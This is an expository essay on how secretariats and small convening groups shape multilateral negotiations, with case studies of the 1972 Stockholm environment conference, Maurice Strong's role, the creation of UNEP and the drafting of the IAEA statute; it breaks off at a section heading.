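# How secretariats and small convening groups shape international negotiations on emerging technologies

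## How multilateral negotiations are run and who can steer them

In a multilateral negotiation, three or more governments try to agree on one text, such as a treaty, a declaration, a plan of action or the statute of a new organisation. Governments have used such negotiations to write rules for new technologies from atomic energy in the 1950s to artificial intelligence in the 2020s. The governments make the decisions, but a few dozen people do much of the preparation. They draw up the agenda, draft the text and work out what each delegation might accept.

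A secretariat is the permanent or temporary staff who serve an international organisation, treaty or conference and answer to its member states. A chair, usually a diplomat, presides over the talks and often drafts compromise text; two people who share the post are co-chairs. Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, steer many UN General Assembly texts to agreement. A core group is a few like-minded states that lead a negotiation and recruit others to it. "Convening group" is a broader term for any small set of states, officials or private persons who jointly call and prepare a negotiation or dialogue, with or without a formal mandate. Political scientists have long disagreed about whether such people change what governments agree or only handle the paperwork for agreements that powerful states would have reached anyway.

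Somebody has to organise multilateral talks, because it is impractical for every pair of states to negotiate separately. An hour of talks between each pair of the UN's 193 member states would take 18,528 hours (193 × 192 ÷ 2). The six states that negotiated the Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, formed only 15 pairs. In pairwise talks, a change that pleases one partner may also undo a deal with another. Blocs such as the European Union reduce the number of pairs, since their members often take a common position, but the members have to meet first to agree on it.

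### From mandate to follow-up

A negotiation starts from a mandate, a decision by a body such as the General Assembly that fixes the subject, often a deadline, and sometimes whether the result will be legally binding. Core groups have their best opportunity at this stage, because they can write the draft resolution and collect co-sponsors. A government that hopes to host the conference can offer a venue and money. The secretariat has no vote, but it supplies background papers and perhaps quiet encouragement. The future chair is at most a candidate. The World Health Organization's 2013 plan against noncommunicable diseases (cancer, diabetes, heart disease and lung disease) began this way. Ege, Bauer and Wagner (2021), in *How do international bureaucrats affect policy outputs?*, trace it to 2010, when several states, led by Russia, took the subject to the General Assembly. A high-level meeting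 followed, and the WHO's Executive Board then asked the Director-General to develop a plan.

Before a large conference opens, a preparatory committee of states settles the agenda and draft texts. The committee usually elects a chair, who proposes the order of business and so influences which disputes are discussed early. The secretariat writes the meeting papers. Core-group members seek posts on the committee, while the host's diplomats ask other governments whether they will attend and how senior their delegates will be. Some organisations have a standing board for this preparatory work, such as the Governing Body of the International Labour Organization (ILO). It put working conditions in global supply chains on the agenda of the ILO's conference after the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza factories in Bangladesh killed more than a thousand workers.

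Once someone has written the first draft, everyone else has to ask for changes to it. The secretariat may write it, the chair may issue a text in their own name, or a host or core group can propose a complete draft if the rules allow it. In the supply-chain talks, the ILO's secretariat wrote both the background report and the draft conclusions. A working party of governments, employers and workers then debated those conclusions for three days, followed by two days of consultation. Initially, workers' representatives wanted a new convention or recommendation, while employers wanted voluntary measures by companies.

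Small groups do much of the bargaining. Delegations put square brackets around disputed words, and the chair sends the hardest passages to a small group that usually meets without a public record. The chair can influence who takes part. Secretariat staff keep the master copy, suggest wording and tell the chair where a delegation might compromise. A host minister can telephone a counterpart who has more authority than the delegate in the room. Core-group members divide up the undecided states to lobby. Small delegations are at the greatest disadvantage at this stage because two people cannot attend five parallel meetings.

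States then decide whether to adopt the text. Under the consensus rule, they adopt it only if no participating state formally objects, and the chair judges whether silence amounts to consent. Other conferences vote. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a default majority of two thirds for adopting a treaty text at an international conference. The secretariat advises on procedure, while the host and the core group count supporters and look for something to offer any remaining objectors.

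Follow-up can last for decades. States ratify, report and meet again, and the core group presses those that fall behind. A chair may stay on through the first review or hand over to a successor, and a host may offer to house the new body permanently. The secretariat often gains influence in these years, because it collects the reports and prepares the next agenda while the diplomats rotate to other posts.

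### Three channels of influence

Agenda-setting means deciding which questions states negotiate, in what order and from which draft. In the WHO case, member states raised the subject, but the secretariat did much to shape it. Staff linked the four diseases to four risk factors (unhealthy diet, physical inactivity, alcohol and tobacco) and offered a list of 88 interventions, 16 of which they presented as especially cost-effective. Ege and colleagues conclude that this framing had a substantial effect on the plan's content. One of their sources, who thought that no country had a comparable vision, was a WHO official judging the organisation's own work. However, a separate study of the episode also found that the framing had been necessary.

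Brokering means finding a compromise that the parties have not found themselves and persuading them to accept it. The broker can be a head of state. *A New Statecraft?* (Moravcsik 1999), a study of five European treaty negotiations, describes how French president François Mitterrand did this while France held the European Community's rotating presidency. Mitterrand visited every member's capital and removed obstacles to what became the Single European Act, the mid-1980s treaty that prepared the single market.

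Building participation means bringing in states and groups that would otherwise stay away, lack capacity or object later. It does not give the convener control over what they want. Between 1979 and 1984 Etienne Davignon, a member of the European Commission, the European Community's executive body, encouraged multinational companies to form a European Roundtable of Industrialists. These companies had belonged to separate national business associations, where other firms outnumbered them. The Roundtable at first discouraged the Commission from pursuing its single-market programme, and became an influential supporter only after governments had agreed to it.

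### Leaders, agents and sceptics

The usual terms for these roles come from Oran Young, an American scholar of international institutions. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young 1991) distinguishes three forms of leadership. Structural leadership turns material power, such as a large market or an army, into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leadership uses negotiating skill to present an issue so that a deal looks possible, invent options and line up support. Intellectual leadership uses ideas to change how the participants understand the problem, often years before drafting begins. Young holds that much of what leadership achieves comes from the interaction of the three. A secretariat has almost no structural power and so depends on a government to supply it, as even Maurice Strong did when he ran the secretariat of the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment.

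Young considered charisma as a fourth form and rejected it because he saw no evidence that it mattered much in bargaining of this kind. But a 1976 study by Bhattacharya credited the secretariat of the UN Conference on Trade and Development with a significant part in the 1970 agreement on tariff preferences for developing countries, and listed the charismatic leadership of its head, Raúl Prebisch, among the reasons.

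Other scholars start from delegation, in which a group of states (the principal) gives a task to a body (the agent) that has some freedom in how to do it. Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) set out the reasoning in the *Introduction* to a volume on environmental secretariats. States delegate when they fail to coordinate directly. They cannot write instructions for every contingency, and the agent learns things they do not know. How far the agent can pursue its own aims depends on how well the states can monitor and punish it.

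A secretariat has more room to act when states are divided. States that deal with it only as a body are a collective principal. If they also deal with it individually, they are multiple principals, and the staff can ally with some of them against the rest. The secretariat of the UN desertification convention, for instance, was pivotal in creating a permanent committee to review implementation, which most donor countries had not wanted. A secretariat has less room when power among the states is concentrated or when powerful states are watching it. Finkelstein observed in 1974 that institutions tend to have more autonomy when their powerful members pay them little attention. Principal-agent theory explains less when two secretariats face similar governments but differ in influence. For those cases, Jörgens and colleagues look to expertise, institutional memory and the quality of the staff's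 leadership.

Moravcsik doubts that states need help from a handful of international officials. National governments employ millions of people, gather vast amounts of information and have negotiated with one another for generations. Officials might launch proposals, mediate, or mobilise support inside countries, but he argues that each of these is valuable only if it is scarce. In Moravcsik (1999), *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, a reply to criticism from Young, he reduces the argument to two conditions for officials to make a difference. A shortage of information or ideas must be keeping governments from a deal that would benefit them, and the officials must have privileged access to what is missing. Otherwise their efforts are redundant, because someone else would have done the same, or futile, because the states would not have agreed anyway.

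In his rival account, each government has a fallback, meaning what it would get without a deal, and officials play no role. A government with a good fallback can hold out for more. In the textbook version, the Nash bargaining solution, the parties settle on the division that maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. Suppose two states divide ten units, and one could secure four without a deal while the other would get nothing. The first then takes seven and the second three.

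Moravcsik tested this against the Treaty of Rome, the common agricultural policy of the 1960s, the European Monetary System of the 1970s, the Single European Act and the 1991 Maastricht agreement on monetary and political union. He found that Community officials made a distinctive contribution only to the Single European Act. Its hundreds of technical measures involved so many ministries that no national official had both the knowledge and the incentive to assemble them, and the firms that stood to gain had not yet organised. Even there, in his view, the officials helped governments find a deal but did not change who gained most from it.

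Young objected that threats, promises and bluffs can trap negotiators in positions that a skilled leader could help them leave, and cited the length of trade rounds and nuclear arms talks. Moravcsik answered that a government with reason to hide its intentions from a rival has the same reason to hide them from a mediator. He attributed most delay to domestic politics. Arms talks dragged on while some governments were unenthusiastic, then concluded quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims.

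The objection applies much more to international officials than to small groups, because Moravcsik expects interested governments, or disinterested third ones, to do the organising. The convening group in the Maastricht talks was small. Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held the presidency in turn and managed the political side of the negotiation with fewer than a dozen officials from the secretariat of the Council, the body in which the member governments meet. Moravcsik also warns that the Community may be an extreme case, since its members were a dozen or so rich democracies with capable civil services and forty years of practice in bargaining with one another. He and Young agree that good bargains may be harder to find with more parties, less experienced governments or looser rules, as at most UN conferences.

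### How to tell whether an organiser mattered

Ege and colleagues credit a secretariat with influence only if its staff wanted a particular option, they worked for it, and a researcher can trace the option's presence in the final text to that work. The obvious test is to compare the secretariat's drafts with the final text, but a match can mislead. Leon Lindberg, an early historian of European integration, wrote that the agricultural rules of the 1960s did not differ markedly from the European Commission's initial proposals. Moravcsik argues instead that the Commission had sought low support prices and open markets, the governments chose high prices and protection, and the Commission kept its place in the talks by reversing its position. On his reading, later drafts matched the outcome because the Commission had followed the governments. Drafts also survive when no state cares enough to contest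 them. States have usually rewritten the biodiversity secretariat's drafts on contested questions and accepted its technical ones with minor amendments.

The timing of proposals helps show whether officials led governments or followed them. At Maastricht, many governments circulated detailed proposals, including some complete draft treaties, and the Commission's papers arrived late. The Single European Act is the only case in Moravcsik's sample in which Community officials produced detailed proposals resembling the final deal before governments did.

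Acting first does not prove that a secretariat or convening group was needed. To show that, a researcher has to apply the counterfactual test and ask what would have happened if the group had been absent or passive. The answer depends largely on whether others would have done the same thing. If several governments were ready to propose the same compromise, who proposed it explains little; Moravcsik compares it to the presence of oxygen in explaining a particular fire. Since a conference can't be rerun, researchers have to judge from what other actors knew, wanted and were preparing at the time. That requires archives and interviews in several capitals, which few studies attempt.

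The choice of cases matters as much, because scholars have tended to pick famous successes with an energetic official at the centre. Such a sample cannot show how often equally energetic officials failed. Walter Hallstein, the European Commission's first president, seemed to succeed for several years, but in 1965 he challenged France over farm finance, provoked a six-month boycott and lost. Ege and colleagues chose their two cases because complex problems and divided states made influence likely in both. Their evidence shows how secretariats exert influence, but not how often they do.

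Findings about influence also depend on how it is defined. Ege and colleagues count only changes to the content of a decision and exclude neutral brokering. By that measure, a chair who saves a failing deal without altering its terms has no influence, even though the deal might have failed without the chair.

Participants' memoirs tend to overstate the author's part. A secretariat official remembers the drafting but did not hear the phone call in which two heads of government settled the matter. People also write more readily about talks that succeeded, and they have reputations to protect. Arthur Cockfield, a vice-president of the Commission under Jacques Delors, later wrote that the Community moved forward when it had a president as forceful and visionary as Delors. One of Delors's associates claimed that he had written every phrase of the 1989 report that laid out the path to monetary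 union. But when Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee that issued the report, including Delors, none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had made or blocked. Roy Jenkins, an earlier Commission president, was more modest and put his share in the Franco-German monetary proposals of 1978 at less than 25 percent, though Moravcsik thinks even that is too high.

Serving officials have the opposite incentive. They protect a reputation for neutrality and often present their own preferences as those of a member state, so the written record may understate what they did. Jörgens and colleagues consider this concealment a main reason well-documented cases of secretariat influence remain scarce. To get around it, some researchers now use surveys and maps of who exchanges information with whom.

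## The 1972 Stockholm conference and Maurice Strong's secretariat

The United Nations Conference on the Human Environment met in Stockholm from 5 to 16 June 1972. It was the first global conference on the subject, and more than 1,200 delegates from 113 countries came to discuss pollution, natural resources, cities and the environmental side of economic growth. Maurice Strong, a Canadian who had run an energy company and then his country's aid agency, was its secretary-general, and the delegates gave him a standing ovation at the end. Before his appointment, a few Swedish diplomats had spent about two years deciding what the conference should be about.

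### Sweden's head start

Sweden's mission to the UN proposed the conference in late 1967, in a short statement to the General Assembly by its deputy head. The ambassador, Sverker Åström, did much of the lobbying over the next year, and in December 1968 the Assembly voted unanimously to hold the conference in 1972. Åström then reported home that other delegations expected Sweden to keep leading. In February 1969 he persuaded his government to offer to host, which gave him more say over the agenda. Later that year he managed the talks on a second resolution, which created a preparatory committee of 27 states.

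By January 1969, the UN Secretariat's Office for Science and Technology clearly had too few people and too little expertise to prepare a conference of this size alone. Sweden quietly lent it a diplomat, Lars-Göran Engfeldt, who had recently arrived in New York as second secretary at the Swedish mission. He joined the Secretariat, advised the planners and passed them scientific material from experts in Stockholm. In principal-agent terms, one of the principals now had its own diplomat working inside the agent. This account comes from *Twelve Days in Stockholm, June 1972*, a chapter in a history of the city's part in environmental governance. The chapter relies a good deal on books by Åström and Engfeldt themselves, so it may give the Swedes more credit than other delegations would have.

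Engfeldt soon used his position to arrange, with Åström, for the Secretariat to ask every member state for a national report on its environment and case studies of particular problems. The instructions were deliberately detailed enough that a government had to consult its own scientists to follow them. In many countries officials and researchers had little or no contact, and the Swedes feared that a conference prepared only by UN delegations would change nothing within member states. Swedish embassies distributed Sweden's reports as models, with summaries in five languages, and some Swedish scientists travelled abroad to help foreign officials write theirs.

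More than eighty countries sent reports; *Only One Earth*, a later study that shares its title with the conference's unofficial book, counts 85. The reports gave the planners an overview of the world's environment that nobody had had before. It was hardly neutral, because the officials and scientists who wrote the reports for the conference could leave out whatever embarrassed their governments. Sweden was also selective, choosing acid rain for its main case study, in which a team under the meteorologist Bert Bolin described how sulphur pollution crosses borders. The study strengthened the case for international action that Sweden was already making in the OECD, the organisation of industrialised countries.

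Åström set out an agenda at the preparatory committee's first session, in New York in March 1970, before Strong became head of the secretariat. He asked for a declaration of principles, for treaties on specific problems such as pesticides, and for a worldwide system to monitor everything from marine pollution to carbon dioxide. He also said that environmental action had to be part of economic and social development everywhere.

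### Strong takes over

Åström helped to choose Strong as his successor as the leading organiser, urging the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, to ask his Canadian counterpart, Pierre Trudeau, for him. *Twelve Days in Stockholm* dates the recruitment to early 1970 in one place, but its narrative has Strong signing on several months after the March session, with Swedish officials leading until the autumn. He was certainly at work by February 1971, because the United Nations (1971) report on the committee's second session, in Geneva, includes a statement by the conference's secretary-general. Autumn 1970 is therefore the best estimate for the handover, which left Strong about twenty months before the conference.

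Sweden wanted someone developing countries would trust. Many of them suspected that rich countries would use the environment as a pretext for limiting their growth, and the head of an aid agency could answer that suspicion better than a European environment official. Strong had to borrow power from governments, as Young notes, and he did so from the first day, since two prime ministers had arranged his appointment and Sweden was supplying staff and scientists.

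Keith Johnson, a Jamaican diplomat, chaired the preparatory committee, which met four times between March 1970 and March 1972. Governments without a seat could send observers, and the United Nations report on the first session lists observers from twenty. Most sessions lasted about two weeks, but at the fourth the committee decided to try to finish in five days, a week ahead of schedule, according to the United Nations report on that session. The preparations also extended beyond New York and Geneva, with regional seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut.

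Meanwhile the organisers reduced hundreds of reports from governments and international organisations to some 700 pages of official documents. Few delegations are likely to have read the originals, so whoever decided what to keep had considerable power over the agenda. By contrast, a working group of governments, open to all UN members, drafted the Declaration. It began in May 1971 and had agreed on the main points by early 1972. Another group, on marine pollution, produced a draft that became a treaty against dumping waste at sea. A meeting of 91 countries completed the treaty in London in November 1972.

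Strong also wanted scientific advice that the conference could act on. At his request, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment, which the International Council of Scientific Unions had founded in 1969, drew up a plan for a global network of monitoring stations. Bengt Lundholm, the Swedish zoologist who led the work, had been promoting such a network since 1968. Carroll Wilson, a management professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised the conference leadership, organised a three-week workshop near Stockholm in the summer of 1971. Thirty atmospheric scientists from fourteen countries wrote a report there on human influence on the climate. All but one of the scientists came from industrialised countries.

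On paper, both groups got what they wanted. The conference endorsed the core of Lundholm's plan and called for a climate monitoring network, and 23 of its 109 recommendations involved monitoring. The scientists used the conference to win money and equipment, while Strong used their reputations to give it authority. The resulting system, Earthwatch, later proved hard to maintain for financial, technical and political reasons.

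### Founex and the threat of a boycott

Monitoring stations did not reassure governments that wanted to industrialize. Brazil was the most outspoken. It opposed trade restrictions imposed on environmental grounds, and according to Dialogue Earth's *Stockholm 1972*, Brazilian delegates also complained that the UN was giving too much attention to new subjects such as the oceans and space. They rejected any duty to inform other countries of environmental disasters if that duty infringed national sovereignty.

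The Swedes had tried persuasion in 1970, when they sent a systems analyst, Lars Ingelstam, to Brazil. He was officially there to advise on the national report, but he was also supposed to convince Brazilian officials that environmental cooperation was compatible with economic growth. Scientists at MIT were then building the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a book that would soon give the impression that the two were incompatible. Brazil continued to criticise the conference after Ingelstam's visit.

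Strong and the British economist Barbara Ward tried to change the argument. Ward initiated two meetings of leading development economists, one at Columbia University in 1970 and the other in June 1971 at Founex, a small Swiss resort. The Founex group argued that poor countries had serious environmental problems of their own, that most of these came from poverty, and that development would therefore do much to solve them. Even a finance minister with no interest in the environment for its own sake could accept a programme framed this way, because it gave him a reason to ask for aid.

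Åström had said something similar in general terms fifteen months earlier, but Founex turned the idea into an argument detailed enough for diplomats to use. The Declaration's preamble attributes most environmental problems in developing countries to "under-development". Several of the Declaration's principles call for economic measures, including stable commodity prices and additional aid to cover environmental costs. The United States put on record that it did not consider itself obliged to give more aid or change its aid policies. Developing countries had got their view of the problem into the text, but without any firm commitment of money.

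Strong lobbied the governments of developing countries in person throughout the preparations. *Twelve Days in Stockholm* attributes the absence of a boycott by these countries largely to his travels and the long preparatory process, though it adds that their suspicions never disappeared. Indira Gandhi, the only foreign head of government to attend, gave the conference's best-known speech, in which she asked, "Are not poverty and need the greatest polluters?"

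The book *Only One Earth* served a similar purpose. Strong commissioned Ward and the French microbiologist René Dubos to write it, and they collected contributions from 152 experts in 58 countries. The book gave the conference its slogan. Because it was unofficial, Strong could put an argument in front of every delegate without first negotiating it or getting delegations to approve the text.

### What the conference adopted

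The conference adopted a Declaration of 26 principles, an Action Plan of 109 recommendations and a resolution on a new UN environment body. Principle 21, which proved the most important for lawyers, affirmed that states are responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction.

Most of the UN Secretariat's draft recommendations evidently survived the conference in recognisable form. *Resources*, the magazine of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, reported soon afterwards that the conference's 109 recommendations closely followed those the Secretariat had worked out over the preceding year and a half, though it did not count how many had changed. The US Department of State's *UN Conference on the Human Environment* (1972), a round-up written within a week of the closing session,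 supports this account. It identifies recommendations by their paragraph numbers in the preparatory documents, as the conference had amended them, and notes that delegates wrote some paragraphs from scratch in Stockholm.

That is weaker evidence for Strong's influence than it looks. His staff had based the drafts partly on governments' own reports, and 27 governments had reviewed the preparations in four sessions. Governments could also accept some of the recommendations without giving up much. The conference endorsed a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling almost unanimously, and less than a month later the International Whaling Commission ignored it.

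Christian Herter, vice-chairman of the American delegation, wrote to the secretary of state in July 1972 that the conference had been "a considerable success in terms of U.S. interests". His *Report of the United States Delegation to the United Nations Conference* (Herter, 1972) says that the United States supported all but two of the 109 recommendations. The other two, on compensation for developing countries and on an international housing fund, passed anyway. Herter thought that Strong and his "small staff", together with UN and Swedish personnel, had performed magnificently in the preparations and at the conference. Because the report was confidential, he had no obvious reason to flatter Strong, but a satisfied delegation tends to think well of the organisers. The report praises how Strong ran the conference but does not say that he changed anyone's position.

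Herter was much harsher about the UN's specialised agencies, the separate organisations for subjects such as health, food, education and atomic energy. He wrote that they fought the Americans throughout over the proposed environment body, which they feared would restrict their own environmental work. UNESCO, the education and science agency, lobbied Belgium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency lobbied the United States itself. The agencies also lobbied developing countries and were behind a series of amendments that Herter called "crippling".

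The Americans and their allies defeated almost all of these. The agencies were secretariats too, with permanent staff, their own experts and years of contact with national ministries. Strong's temporary office had much less of each, but it wanted roughly what the United States wanted.

### The Soviet boycott and China's late objections

Strong's diplomacy could not prevent a boycott by the Soviet Union and most of its allies. Borzoni (2022), in *The Nixon Administration on the Way to Stockholm 1972*, traces the dispute through American archives. Western governments insisted on the "Vienna formula", which limited full participation to members of the UN, its specialised agencies, the International Court of Justice or the atomic energy agency. West Germany therefore qualified, but East Germany did not. The United States offered to admit East Germans as technical advisers, which Moscow refused.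 After the General Assembly confirmed the formula in December 1971, the Soviet bloc stayed away from the working group on the Declaration and later from the conference itself.

The same quarrel over East Germany had nearly wrecked a European environmental meeting in Prague in May 1971. The governments settled it by downgrading a ministerial conference to a symposium, at which East German experts sat at a separate table as guests of the hosts. Downgrading Stockholm in the same way would have defeated much of its purpose. Palme sounded out the West Germans about inviting East Germany, again without result. Founex had worked because the organisers could change what the conference said about development, but no environmental text could settle the recognition of East Germany, which was a matter for Bonn, Washington and Moscow.

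The Soviet absence seems to have done little harm at the meeting. By Herter's account, only four or five speakers mentioned it, and only in passing. Romania and Yugoslavia came anyway. *Resources* noted that the Soviets had raised no important differences of principle before they withdrew, and that everyone assumed both German states would soon join the UN.

China attended and caused more trouble by demanding that the conference reopen the draft Declaration. The People's Republic had taken over the Chinese seat at the UN only in October 1971, when the drafting was well advanced, and it sent an observer to the preparatory committee the following March. Many countries wanted to accept the text unchanged, but some developing countries agreed with China, and on 8 June the conference created a new working group open to every participating state. The group met day and night until the conference's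 final day.

China objected most strongly to the wording on population and on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. Hans Blix, a Swedish lawyer and later foreign minister, took a leading part in the negotiations, while Strong and the conference's Swedish president, Ingemund Bengtsson, pushed for a settlement. The conference adopted the Declaration by acclamation, and China asked for the record to show that it had not taken part in the vote. South Africa, Uruguay, Portugal, the United States and Turkey also had reservations on individual principles, according to AALCO, the Asian-African legal consultative organisation.

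Careful preparation protected only some of the text once it was reopened. Principle 21 survived, but a draft principle requiring states to share information about activities that might harm the environment abroad did not, largely because Brazil opposed it. The conference passed that draft on to the General Assembly. The State Department thought the preparatory committee's version was better balanced and more clearly focused on the environment, but it understood why governments that had not used their earlier chance to contribute now wanted their main concerns included. All UN members had been free to join the drafting group in New York, but this was of little use to governments with few diplomats and of no use to any that had not yet taken their seats.

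### The "Brussels group"

Some Western governments may have organised in advance against an ambitious conference. Officials from Belgium, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United States met secretly before Stockholm as the "Brussels Group", according to the Jamaica Observer's *Secret club cripples UN environment talks* (2002), a news-agency summary of a January 2002 *New Scientist* article on British government papers newly released after thirty years. A Foreign Office note of July 1971 called the group "an unofficial policy-making body to concert the views of the principal governments concerned". The note's author wanted to keep it informal and confidential, expected criticism from "the Swedes and others", and advised against including "awkward bedfellows".

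The quotations are specific, and there is no particular reason to doubt that the group existed. Its effect is less certain, because the evidence is an agency's summary of a magazine's reading of one government's files. The main claim is that the group confined the agenda to a few subjects, such as cross-border pollution, and kept out trade and economic activity. This does not fit the results. The State Department's list of achievements includes recommendations on development aid, population policy, human settlements and the danger that environmental rules would become trade barriers against poor countries.

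There is better evidence for a narrower claim. Britain reportedly wanted above all to exclude controls on sonic booms and on pollution of the upper atmosphere, to protect Concorde, the Franco-British supersonic airliner. *Twelve Days in Stockholm* independently describes supersonic transport as a sensitive subject for both countries and says it was debated in a parallel forum, outside the official agenda. Herter also recalled that Britain had been very negative throughout the preparatory committee, although it then sent ministers to Stockholm who could hardly have been more cooperative.

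American membership is harder to interpret. The United States arrived with about a hundred proposals of its own and a plan for a large environment fund, which a government trying to cripple the conference would be unlikely to do. It may have wanted a strong conference on some subjects and silence on others. We can't tell from the adopted recommendations which proposals a private caucus stopped before anyone wrote them down.

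### Who wanted an independent UN Environment Programme

In December 1972 the General Assembly created the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), as the conference had recommended, and Strong became its first executive director. Four weeks before the conference opened, Canadian officials were already preparing a memorandum for their prime minister on his candidacy. Strong may therefore have had a personal interest in how much freedom the new organisation's staff would have.

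Michael Manulak, a political scientist, studied that question using Canadian, Swedish and British government files and the papers of Strong and his colleagues held at Harvard. He found that the United States and other powerful countries tried to give UNEP's secretariat as much formal autonomy as possible, meaning freedom to act without prior approval from a council of member states. Developing countries wanted strong intergovernmental control.

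Manulak argues that governments think ahead when they design a secretariat. A rich state expects to influence the staff informally later, through money, expertise and personal contacts. Formal control by a council would hinder it, since it would have one vote among dozens. A poor state has few of those informal means, so its best protection is a council in which it and its allies hold a majority.

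UNEP's finances show how such influence might work. In February 1972 Nixon proposed a voluntary fund, which William Rogers, his secretary of state, had recommended to him as the keystone of American participation. The United States offered up to $40 million of an expected $100 million over five years, provided that others contributed too. UNEP's governing council did not control whether that money arrived, and in the early 1980s the Reagan administration tried to stop paying. West Germany sought influence more openly, asking for a rule that tied seats on the council to contributions. Some developing countries accused West Germany of trying to put the fund under the donors' exclusive control.

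Developing countries got much of what they wanted. The drafters in Stockholm had agreed on a council of 48 states, but Australia, hoping for a seat, forced an increase to 54. In December developing countries led the Assembly in raising the number to 58, with 39 seats going to Africa, Asia and Latin America. Kenya's diplomats then won the headquarters for Nairobi, although the United States preferred Vienna. *Resources* pointed out that a body meant to coordinate other UN agencies would now sit far from them, with a budget for barely more than a dozen environmental specialists. It added that Strong's success in interesting developing countries had helped bring this about.

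Scholars often cite UNEP as a secretariat that leads governments, as it later did in the ozone talks. Manulak's evidence suggests that powerful states had deliberately given its staff the freedom to lead because they expected this to suit them. This doesn't mean that the Americans always liked how the staff used that freedom.

### The conference without Strong

The 1972 conference would have taken place without Strong. Its mandate, date and venue were set before he signed on, and a declaration and a monitoring system were already planned. Some kind of UN environment body would probably have been created as well. The Nixon administration wanted the conference to succeed. It saw the environment as a promising field for cooperation at a time when developing countries were using the UN to attack American policy on economic growth and aid. Twenty-one federal agencies helped to prepare its proposals,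 and it had also produced a draft treaty on ocean dumping. Moravcsik's objection, that governments can usually supply what an energetic official supplies, looks strong on all these points.

Rich countries also had alternatives to Stockholm. By 1970 they were working on pollution through the OECD, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe and a NATO committee that Nixon had promoted, all of which could continue if Stockholm failed. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, Nixon's adviser, called the NATO committee probably the most active and productive international effort of its kind. But according to Borzoni, the State Department regarded Stockholm as the only event that might produce treaties or a new kind of organisation with developing countries taking part.

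So the case for Strong rests mainly on his getting those countries to attend and negotiate seriously. Even in this he had help, since Ward initiated the Founex seminar and the Swedes had begun courting those countries before he did. If he had declined the post, Åström would presumably have looked for someone with a similar background, so it is more useful to compare Strong with a passive secretary-general. Under such a person, the Swedish mission might have carried on as before, backed by a thinly staffed UN office. But Swedish diplomats would have been speaking for a rich country with a grievance about acid rain, and Ingelstam's visit had not won over Brazil.

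It is uncertain how real the threat of a boycott was. The reports of it came from conference planners, who feared a boycott and had good reason to be proud when it did not happen. Most developing countries might have come anyway, because they stood to gain from a UN meeting where they could outvote everyone else, as they soon showed by getting their way on the governing council and Nairobi.

They might have come in a different mood, though. Herter had expected a major confrontation between rich and poor countries and was struck by its absence. He found Brazil, Egypt and India particularly helpful. Some of this was luck, because China, Tanzania and Algeria took the most radical positions and left Brazil defending texts it had helped to write. But Brazil had helped to write them because the preparations had kept it involved for two years. Strong's contribution is most plausible here, and Brazilian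 and Indian government files would be a better test of it than the organisers' recollections.

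## The drafting of the IAEA statute and the Pugwash scientists

When the United States set out to create an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, it had no staff or UN mandate like Maurice Strong's. American diplomats did most of the preparation themselves, with a drafting group of eight and later twelve governments. The agency they designed promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not use its help to make weapons. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) examines it, among other institutions, as a possible model for governing AI.

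President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He wanted governments with nuclear programmes to hand over some of their uranium and fissionable material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. The agency would keep it in a "bank" and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming, leaving slightly less for bombs. Eisenhower said the Soviet Union would have to contribute.

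### Eight governments with something to contribute

The Soviet Union refused to discuss the agency seriously until the United States agreed to renounce the use of nuclear weapons. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that power reactors produce plutonium as a by-product, so spreading nuclear power would spread the means of making bombs. The Americans replied that inspection could deal with this.

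By the summer of 1954, American officials had decided to go ahead without Moscow if necessary. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from October 1956, describes how they chose their partners. They approached Britain and Canada, their closest collaborators on atomic energy, and with their agreement added France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa. Australia and Portugal joined later, so the group then included all the substantial uranium producers outside the Soviet bloc.

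The group had no member from Latin America or Asia, and its only African member was South Africa. American officials saw the problem within months and considered inviting Brazil and India. They decided against it, partly because they thought eight governments were already rather many for drafting. In practice, the United States, Britain and Canada wrote the text, starting from a British draft, and showed it to the other five in March 1955.

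The eight argued most about the Board of Governors, the smaller body that would run the agency between annual meetings of all its members, known as the General Conference. They considered giving each state votes in proportion to its contribution, but experts advised that nobody could reliably compare such different kinds of contribution. Allocating permanent seats to the most advanced countries was also difficult, because all eight wanted one. The draft they circulated in August 1955 proposed a board of sixteen. Five seats would go to the main contributors of material and technical help and five to uranium and thorium producers, so ten were reserved for the kinds of country that had written the draft. The General Conference would elect states to the other six.

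The eight sent this text to all 84 members of the UN and its specialised agencies and asked for comments. They planned to revise it based on the replies and then invite the other members to join, without holding a conference.

### Why the group had to grow

Governments outside the group had been complaining since 1954, when Burma's delegate regretted that nobody had asked Asia or Latin America to help organise the agency. A year later Indonesia's delegate warned against repeating the industrial revolution's division between "haves" and "have-nots". India asked for a larger group of sponsors, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the 1955 debate. To answer the criticism, the eight sponsors promised a conference on the final text, open to all prospective members.

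Meanwhile the Soviet Union had changed its mind. In July 1955 it offered to join the talks and to give the agency 50 kilograms of fissionable material. On 1 October it accepted the draft as a basis for negotiation, with amendments, and proposed a meeting of experts that would include Czechoslovakia. According to the State Department's history, the United States issued its own invitations to the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil that month to prevent Moscow from taking the initiative.

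The eight could probably have founded an agency without these four. Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both advised the American negotiators, recall in *Atoms for Peace* (1957) that for about a year after Eisenhower's speech, the agency seemed likely to draw its members largely from Western Europe and Latin America. But such an agency could not have reduced Soviet stockpiles, and the Soviet Union would have been free to set up a rival scheme with India and other countries that disliked the draft.

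### What the twelve changed

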